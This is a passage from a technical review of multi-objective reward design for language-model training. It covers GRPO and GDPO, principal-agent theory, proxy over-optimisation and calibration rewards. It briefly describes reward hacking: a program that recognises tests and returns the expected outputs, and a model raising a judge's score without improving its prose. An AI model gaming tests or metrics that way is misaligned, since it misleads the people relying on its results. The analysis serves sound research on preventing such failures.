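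Two papers from 2022 cast doubt on such gains. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into both French and Chinese. They first traced a frontier with weighted sums alone, by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Then they trained models with PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods that adjust the weight of each task automatically. All of these models landed on the same frontier, and in most runs the weights hardly moved.

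With French and Romanian, where there was much less data for Romanian, a weighted sum with weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results in both languages. The special methods stayed close to equal weights and did worse.

The special methods were also slower. Computing a separate gradient for each language cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues could use a plain weighted sum to train a network four times as deep for a similar loss of speed, and the deeper network was better in both languages. They attribute many of the earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines. When they simulated a common shortcut, trying only three widely spaced learning rates, the choice of rates changed the results six to seven times as much as random variation between runs.

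Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* without tuning the weights. They added the objectives together and used ordinary regularisation, meaning measures that stop a network from memorising its training data. On image recognition and a reinforcement learning benchmark, no special method consistently beat the plain sum. They argue that the special methods partly act as regularisation, so they look good only when compared with a baseline that lacks it.

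None of these experiments used reinforcement learning on a language model, and later evidence on language models is mixed. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) reports that a variant of MGDA was sometimes unstable and in some cases did worse than the standard way of training on several rewards. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) limits how strongly a related method can correct for conflict. It reports better trade-offs in summarisation and safety than other methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, in tests on models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

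### How GRPO can erase the difference between rewards

Even a well-chosen reward can lose information before it reaches the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, compares several answers to the same question. It computes an advantage for each answer, which determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

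In the sorting example, where three of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of about +1.21 and each failure about −0.72.

When two rewards are summed, GRPO can give an answer that passes both tests the same advantage as one that passes only one. Suppose there are two answers and two pass/fail rewards, one for correctness and one for format. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, which GRPO normalises to advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the mean and standard deviation also double, so the advantages stay the same.

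*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by normalising each reward separately and adding the results. It then normalises the sums over the whole batch to keep the numbers in a stable range. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41.

Separate normalisation can also distinguish between answers with the same total reward. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and the last is both wrong and badly formatted. The first three have a total of 1, so GRPO gives each of them +0.5. GDPO gives the correct answer +0.63 and the two well-formatted ones +0.37, because correctness was rarer in the group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish between answers with the same weighted total, whereas separate normalisation usually can.

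GDPO with equal weights fails when every answer in a group passes exactly one of the two tests, because the two sets of normalised scores cancel and all the advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues give such a group, with two answers passing only the first test and one passing only the second, as a case that GDPO can handle, but it cannot do so with equal weights.

Slightly before GDPO, *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, and similarly proposed normalising each reward. The same problem occurs with floors. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the algorithm normalises the sum of a reward and a constraint, changing λ alters the influence of both. For example, if coding and writing scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, raising the λ on writing from 1 to 3 cuts the coefficient on coding from 0.71 to 0.32.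 Normalising the two separately before applying λ avoids this.

### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues first compared the algorithms on tool calling, where a model must call the right software function in the right format. Over five runs with a small Qwen2.5 model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a simpler fix, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

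On mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. These results are for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a hard mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

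GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures here, but with the ordinary length reward the model was still less accurate than before training. On other benchmarks, GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. In coding, GDPO with two rewards raised the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about the same, and GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

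The last two rows of the table show the looser form of strict priority, which was used because changing the weights had given poor control. Length is much easier to learn than correctness. The smaller model that Liu and colleagues tested earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model went over the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Once the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, changing the weight had a steady and predictable effect. With GDPO the model also became more accurate than the original, although AIME has so few problems that the gain of 2.3 points is less than one extra problem solved.

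*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) offers independent support from image generation. Training on either faithfulness to the prompt or visual appeal alone made the other worse, but training on both with GDPO raised appeal by 3.5% and faithfulness by 10.5%, compared with a 6.8% gain in faithfulness from training on it alone. This fits the earlier finding that a second objective can help training find solutions that do better on the first.

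*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, is much less favourable to GDPO. It lists four attempts with variants of the method, none of which beat a simpler baseline with a single combined reward. It attributes the plain version's failure to normalising all five rewards equally, which diluted the signal for correctness. One of the other runs ran out of memory, so the four failures are not equally strong evidence against the method. The paper recommends giving side rewards only for correct answers, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' best result on AIME.

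GDPO also does not ensure that each answer is good on every count. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to help caregivers, points out that GDPO treats safety as one normalised reward among several. Because GDPO adds these rewards together, a conversation with a safety violation can still earn a positive advantage if its other scores are high enough. A lab that wants to enforce a minimum level of safety has to add that constraint separately.

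### Weights that change during training

A lab could shift weight to a harder objective once the model has learned an easier one. Lu and colleagues tested two ways to automate this shift on Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity.

Their first method leaves the relative weights alone and rewards progress on the frontier. It measures progress by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of all the score pairs that some model found so far can match or beat. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with scores of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7) cover an area of 0.55, and finding a model with (0.8, 0.7) would raise it to 0.56. Whenever training expands the area by some amount ΔHV, the method multiplies the next rewards by

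0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

The factor is 0.5 when there is no progress and approaches 2 as progress increases. The method improved all three scores for some starting weights but lowered accuracy for others. In GRPO's standard form, multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. The differences under GRPO may therefore be due more to chance than to the method.

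The second method changes the weights at each step, multiplying the weight of objective *i* by exp(η*I*ᵢ/μ) and then rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. η and μ control the speed of change, and *I*ᵢ is the inner product of the objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large, which suggests there is more to learn, or if improving it also improves the others. The weight on brevity quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy.

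Lu and colleagues compared this method with three fixed sets of weights. The table gives the range of results for the fixed weights under three training algorithms:

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 0.830–0.836 | 831–861 | 0.948–0.960 |
| GRPO | Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 0.755–0.764 | 1,336–1,375 | 0.825–0.850 |
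| REINFORCE | Changing | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 0.815–0.830 | 824–1,100 | 0.905–0.940 |
| RLOO | Changing | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

Under GRPO, answers became more than a fifth shorter with no loss of accuracy. The method also reached its frontier in about six fewer training steps on average, out of roughly 70. But Lu and colleagues tried only three sets of weights, none of which gave accuracy more than half the total. Xin and colleagues' experience with translation suggests that trying more sets of weights might have closed some of the gap. Lu and colleagues also report that on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate and their methods helped little.

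### Nine methods compared

Two of the same researchers, Lu and Jiang (2026), ran the broadest test so far in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They compared nine ways of combining rewards, including a weighted sum, a Lagrange multiplier, a smoothed variant of the lower-score rule, changing weights and MGDA. They again trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly.

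Qwen2.5-1.5B ended training with an accuracy of 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward, and 0.359 when the reward was a weighted sum of accuracy, brevity and clarity. Under nearly every method, accuracy rose early in training and then fell while brevity and clarity improved. With MGDA, accuracy fell by as much as 0.42 from its peak. The Lagrange multiplier and the smoothed rule kept more accuracy than the weighted sum but produced much longer answers.

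The same procedure gave different results on the newer Qwen3-1.7B. With the weighted sum, accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak. One other method failed to learn anything, and the remaining seven improved all three scores. This is the clearest evidence against relying on a simple weighted sum, although it tested only one fixed set of weights, whereas Xin and colleagues tried a range. The model seems to matter at least as much as the method, since 18 of the 19 runs on these problems that met Lu and Jiang's definition of interference used the two Qwen2.5 models.

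The most extreme failure was in summarisation. A very short summary is easy to keep free of errors because it says so little. As training rewarded summaries for being faithful to the article, their average length fell from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the article's content fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for when a small training step improves a given objective. The change in the average coding score is approximately a step size η times the covariance between the coding score and the combined reward, taken over the model's current answers. In other words, coding improves if answers with a higher combined reward also tend to have better code. For a weighted sum of coding and writing, this covariance is

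*w* × Var(*a*) + (1 − *w*) × Cov(*a*, *b*)

Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, so better code tends to come with worse prose. Coding improves if *w* is above one third, and writing improves if *w* is below two thirds. Any weight in between improves both, even though the scores are negatively correlated.

The rule covers only one small step, and the covariance changes as the model changes. In a test of following instructions, the rule correctly identified helpfulness as the objective that would not improve. On the mathematics problems, however, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was almost never negative.

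To counter such losses, Lu and Jiang built COVER, a method that raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight. A lab could also set that weight from the start, so the comparison with an ordinary weighted sum does not show how much of the gain came from adjusting the weight automatically. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation.

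### Combining criteria in a prompt

Labs can also improve a system by rewriting its prompt, without changing any parameters. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, tried this with a judge model, a language model that scores other models' outputs. The judge had to rate news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. At each step, one language model criticised its ratings, a second turned the criticism into suggested edits, and a third rewrote the prompt. They measured success by how closely the judge's ratings correlated with those of human experts.

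In six of ten set-ups, no rewritten prompt beat the initial one, which only told the judge to rate each quality from 1 to 5. To find out why, Darshan and Divekar examined the second model's suggested edits. The suggestions scored 9.0 out of 10 for focus when the model handled one criterion at a time, but 3.7 when it handled all four together. Part of that drop comes from how focus was defined, because a 10 requires feedback to address exactly one criterion.

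A second experiment avoids this problem. Darshan and Divekar optimised the instructions for each criterion separately, and the average correlation was 0.305 when the judge rated one criterion at a time. When they combined the best instructions for each criterion in a single prompt, the correlation fell to 0.220, below the 0.284 of the plain starting prompt. The correlation for consistency fell most, from 0.363 to 0.105, while that for relevance rose from 0.168 to 0.257. The loss did not come from the optimisation itself, but from instructions that worked well alone interfering with one another when the judge followed them together. Optimising had a small effect even in the best case, a gain of 0.031 for a single criterion, but a repeat with stronger DeepSeek models also found that it helped most when there was only one criterion.

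## What happens to a quality that the reward leaves out?

A quality that the reward leaves out can get worse, stay the same or improve. It tends to get worse when it competes with the rewarded quality for a limited resource, such as effort or answer length. It tends to improve when both qualities depend on the same skill, at least until training pushes the rewarded score very high. Economists worked out much of this decades before AI labs encountered it.

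### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) began *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage.

Suppose a worker splits ten units of effort, spending *x* on a measured task and *y* on an unmeasured one. The employer values the result at √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit spent on a task adds less than the one before.

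| Effort on *x* | Effort on *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If pay depends only on *x*, the worker puts all ten units into *x*. Moving the first four units from *y* to *x* causes a loss of 0.47, and moving the fifth and last causes a further loss of 0.84.

A fixed wage can do better than a bonus on *x* alone, even if the worker puts in less effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will follow instructions about how to divide that work. If such a worker willingly puts in eight units of effort and splits them evenly, the value is 4. With the bonus, the worker would have to put in sixteen units to produce the same value.

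Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some effort on those unmeasured qualities, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. They think this explains why such bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

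In less extreme cases some bonus is worthwhile. When the employer can measure the first task exactly, their formula for the best bonus per unit of effort reduces to

bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the worker puts more effort into it. Let *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't interact, *C*₁₂ is 0 and the bonus is 1, the full value of the measured work. If *C*₁₂ is 0.5, the bonus falls to 0.5, and if the tasks draw on exactly the same effort, *C*₁₂ is 1 and the bonus is 0. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative, and at −0.5 the bonus rises to 1.5. The employer should then pay more than the measured task is worth, because the bonus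 also improves the unmeasured one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes designing rewards for AI as closely related to this economic problem. The parallel is loose, because a language model does not get tired or enjoy its work. But a model starts reinforcement learning with some ability to write clearly, learned from human text, and it may lose that ability if the lab rewards only code. The closest equivalent to a weak incentive is training less on the coding reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers, would correspond to using separate models.

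### Optimising an incomplete reward to the limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if an optimiser never stops. In its model, the world has *L* attributes, and people want more of each. The reward counts only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). All the attributes draw on a limited resource, and each has a lowest possible value.

They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value there. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the reward and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

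Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed that recommends content. Its value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a value of 16. The highest possible value is 20, with every attribute at 5. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, those two end near 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a value of 14.1. The value may first rise above 16, because revenue and engagement started too low. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true value likewise rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes they rewarded.

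Their second theorem is that optimising an incomplete reward eventually drives true value below any chosen level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called Compactness holds. Compactness roughly means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either running out of resources or pushing the world's value below any chosen level. They also prove the converse, that without Compactness there is no such guarantee.

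### A better condition for harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that Compactness is too weak a condition to show that things will get worse. The guarantee depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall, and in practice the attribute may reach its minimum before much harm occurs. Suppose true value is *x* + *y*, neither can be negative, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20. Rewarding only *x* leads to about (4.25, 0). Value falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether value falls or rises.

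Neth also finds Compactness too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Readability has such a limit, since an explanation that tells the reader nothing is worthless but not infinitely bad. A theory of lost readability should still cover that case.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance holds if, in every best attainable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the reward to the limit then cannot reach the best state.
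- Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising to the limit then does more harm than doing nothing.

Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no state with *y* at zero is worth more than 4.25. It also requires only ranking states from better to worse, without measuring how much better one is than another.

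Whether a lab gains from rewarding code alone therefore depends on where its model starts. A lab with a weak model can gain even if the prose ends up as bad as it can get, while a lab whose model already writes well has more to lose. Neth measures the shortfall from the best attainable state, which is about 2.4 in the example, separately from the loss relative to the start, which is −0.25 for someone who begins at (2, 2). The shortfall is the most it would be worth paying to discover the true objective and optimise it directly, so a lab may have good reason to pay for a better measure of prose even when its models are improving without one.

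These results describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there, as Neth acknowledges. They also assume that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. That is true of effort and of space in a feed, but it is much less obvious that writing worse prose frees resources that a coding model can use elsewhere.

### When the omitted quality improves too

Learning to plan a program might also help a model to plan an explanation. A reward for code alone would then improve both code and prose, and the lab might never notice that it had left prose out of the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a larger bonus in this kind of case.

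Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple version of this link. Suppose a proxy metric equals the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. When a lab selects answers with high scores, the expected gain in true quality is a fixed share of the gain in the score:

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

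If the two variances are equal, a two-point gain on the metric brings a one-point gain in true quality. The metric overstates the improvement, but true quality never falls, however hard the lab selects.

A rewarded quality and an omitted one can stop improving together when no changes are left that help both. In the recommendation example, the feed could at first raise revenue without reducing overall value, but later gains came from reducing diversity and well-being. The two can also separate when the highest scores come from a different kind of answer. Among ordinary programs, those that pass more tests are usually better, but a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs passes all of them and is useless for anything else. If a model almost never writes such programs before training, a strong correlation between tests passed and usefulness in its early outputs is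 weak evidence of what it will write after training.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising a proxy metric so far that the objective it represents stops improving or gets worse. It is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A simple way to study this question is best-of-*n* sampling. A model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, a proxy metric scores them, and the lab keeps the one with the highest score. The metric is usually a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the parameters of the model that writes the answers, and the lab controls how strongly it optimises for the metric by choosing *n*.

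Researchers measure how far selection moves the model's output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after selection. For best-of-*n* the usual formula is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The logarithm is natural, so the KL divergence is measured in nats. We can derive the formula by giving every possible answer a rank *u* from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of *n* has rank *u* with density *nu*^(*n* − 1). The KL divergence is the average of log(*nu*^(*n* − 1)) over the selected answers, which equals log *n* plus *n* − 1 times the average of log *u*. That average is −1/*n*, so the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

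The formula is exact only if ties and repeated answers never occur. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that in general it is an upper bound. If a model answers only yes or no, with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as more answers are sampled. The formula works well for long answers, because a model is unlikely to write the same one twice.

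Gao and colleagues used best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning for what became the standard measurements of over-optimisation. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its preferences between pairs of answers served to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As the researchers optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, with *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

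gain = *d* × (α − β*d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the results are:

| Answers sampled | KL in nats | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Here sampling 60,000 answers brings about as much real improvement as sampling 64. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They also pointed out that independent bell-curve noise could not explain the decline, because such noise never makes true quality fall. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but moved the model much further for the same improvement, so distances in nats are not directly comparable between the two methods. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, also from 2022,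 reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

### What newer work adds

According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the gold score can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain which of these occurs when every answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-*n* succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With two samples, what matters is whether a right answer usually outscores a wrong one. With thousands, only the most extreme scores count, so the group with more widely spread scores tends to win. If right answers score higher on average but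 wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and then does harm. For bell curves, the turning point is roughly

*n*\* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means differ by 1, the turning point is about 7 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A small change in how erratically a reward model scores wrong answers can therefore determine whether heavy sampling is safe. This also resolves the puzzle about noise, because Gao and colleagues assumed in their calculation that the noise was the same for good and bad answers, and Yano and colleagues dropped that assumption.

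They tested the theory with six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, and wrong answers' scores often varied more. They also built a rule that estimates the turning point from the scores alone and stops sampling there. With a reward model that was especially prone to over-optimisation, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where over-optimisation occurred and used fewer samples. It didn't improve accuracy on the other problems.

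Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, settled a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how much it helps to train the reward model on more data. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no real improvement and may make things worse. More comparisons raise the maximum gain, but very slowly. If that maximum were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

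The experiments repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, newer proxy models and up to 8,192 samples per question. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, and far better than growth proportional to *M* or √*M*. With the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, a lab would need to collect far more comparisons of the same kind to reduce over-optimisation substantially.

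*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where over-optimisation begins, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise. The first claim is too strong as a general one, since Gao and colleagues predicted the curve beyond their data and Yano and colleagues estimated the turning point without knowing which answers were right. But both groups could check their predictions against a gold model or a list of correct answers. A lab has neither for readability, so the claim is easier to defend there.

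### Does adding a metric help?

The obvious remedy for a missing quality is to add it to the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest a less demanding version: keep changing the reward so that it counts whatever matters most at the moment. In the effort example, a worker who starts with 2 units on *x* and 8 on *y* should get a bonus for *x* until the split is even. Neth replies that the employer would still have to measure every attribute at some point and know how much each one matters, even though the reason for using a proxy was that the attributes were hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse, though this too requires some way to tell.

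Using several metrics for the same quality helps somewhat. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that retraining a reward model on new human feedback also slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

Any added metric can also become a target. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. She raised the measure without teaching, which is a different problem from neglecting an unmeasured task. When a judge model scores prose, a model can likewise raise its score without writing better.

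In the example of the worker with ten units of effort, the employer could add a metric for *y*. If the metric tracks *y* exactly, a reward of √*x* + √*y* restores the even split and the full value of 4.47. But the worker might also be able to spend effort *g* on appearances, such as removing clichés that no reader had noticed. If a unit of *g* raises the metric twice as much as a unit of real work, the reward becomes √*x* + √(*y* + 2*g*). The worker maximises it by putting 3.3 units into *x*, 6.7 into appearances and none into *y*. The reward is then 5.48, above the 4.47 that real work alone could reach, but the true value is only 1.83, compared with 3.16 without the new metric.

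If a unit spent on appearances raised the metric slightly less than a unit of real work, the worker would ignore appearances and the true value would be 4.47. So the same metric can repair the whole loss or make it worse, depending on how much effort it takes to raise the metric without improving the quality. None of these theories gives that amount for clear prose. A lab can't measure it from a model's ordinary outputs either, because those were produced before anything pushed the metric up. The lab has to train on the metric and then ask readers whether the writing improved.

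## Do trade-offs in language models disappear when the reward is improved?

Many trade-offs disappear, at least partly, when the reward is improved. A model rewarded for stating its confidence accurately, as well as for correct answers, becomes much better at judging its own reliability and loses almost no accuracy. Safety training that includes reasoning problems preserves most of a model's reasoning ability. But a smaller loss often remains, sometimes in a quality the new reward omits, and a better score on the new metric doesn't always carry over to other situations.

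### Correct answers and honest confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual reward for questions with known answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one, so the reward does not discourage overconfidence.

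Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracted a squared error from the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being correct. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it is −*q*². The average is

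*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The final term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by reporting its confidence honestly. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model reports 0.6, but only 0.20 if it reports certainty. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, so it no longer has to trade accuracy against honesty about its confidence.

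This depends on the size of the penalty. If the reward were the squared error alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.24 on average when its confidence was reported honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing. Doubling the penalty in the combined reward causes a similar problem, because an honest 40% answer then averages −0.08 and a deliberate error gets 0. If *p* is the chance of being correct and λ is the weight on the penalty, an honest report earns *p* − λ*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which rises with *p* across its whole range only if λ is at most 1. Damani and colleagues' reward uses λ = 1. They also warn against replacing the squared error with the logarithmic penalty common in forecasting, which has no upper bound. With that penalty, even an honest 60% answer averages −0.07, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

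They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In some questions they had removed the paragraphs that held the answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, measured across ten bands of confidence:

| Reward | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Correct, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
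|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and almost eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar tests, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than before training. The combined reward halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large. In mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% with the combined reward and 72.9% without it, and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

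Part of the trade-off moved to answer length, which the reward did not include. The model wrote out an analysis of its own uncertainty, so its answers to HotpotQA questions averaged 249 tokens instead of 92. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens, and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write the same analysis cut its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The change in the reward therefore reduced calibration error far more than the added analysis did.

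One variant did show a substantial trade-off. Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. This gave the best calibration of all, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, from the original model's 47.8%. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

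### Following instructions without losing other skills

OpenAI had seen similar forgetting with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a model that continued text but often didn't do what users wanted. They trained a reward model on people's rankings of outputs, then used reinforcement learning to raise that reward. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. However, the training lowered scores on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. Such a loss is usually called an alignment tax.

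Ouyang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a stronger penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, which discourages change of any kind. This sharply reduced the reward for following instructions, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. The other was to mix in training on GPT-3's original text, so that each update also had to preserve the model's ability to predict ordinary writing. This reduced the declines in score on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, without making people like the outputs less. The model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

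The comparison suggests that measuring what the model is losing works better than limiting how much it can change. Predicting ordinary text is only a rough proxy for reading comprehension, which may be why the recovery was partial.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

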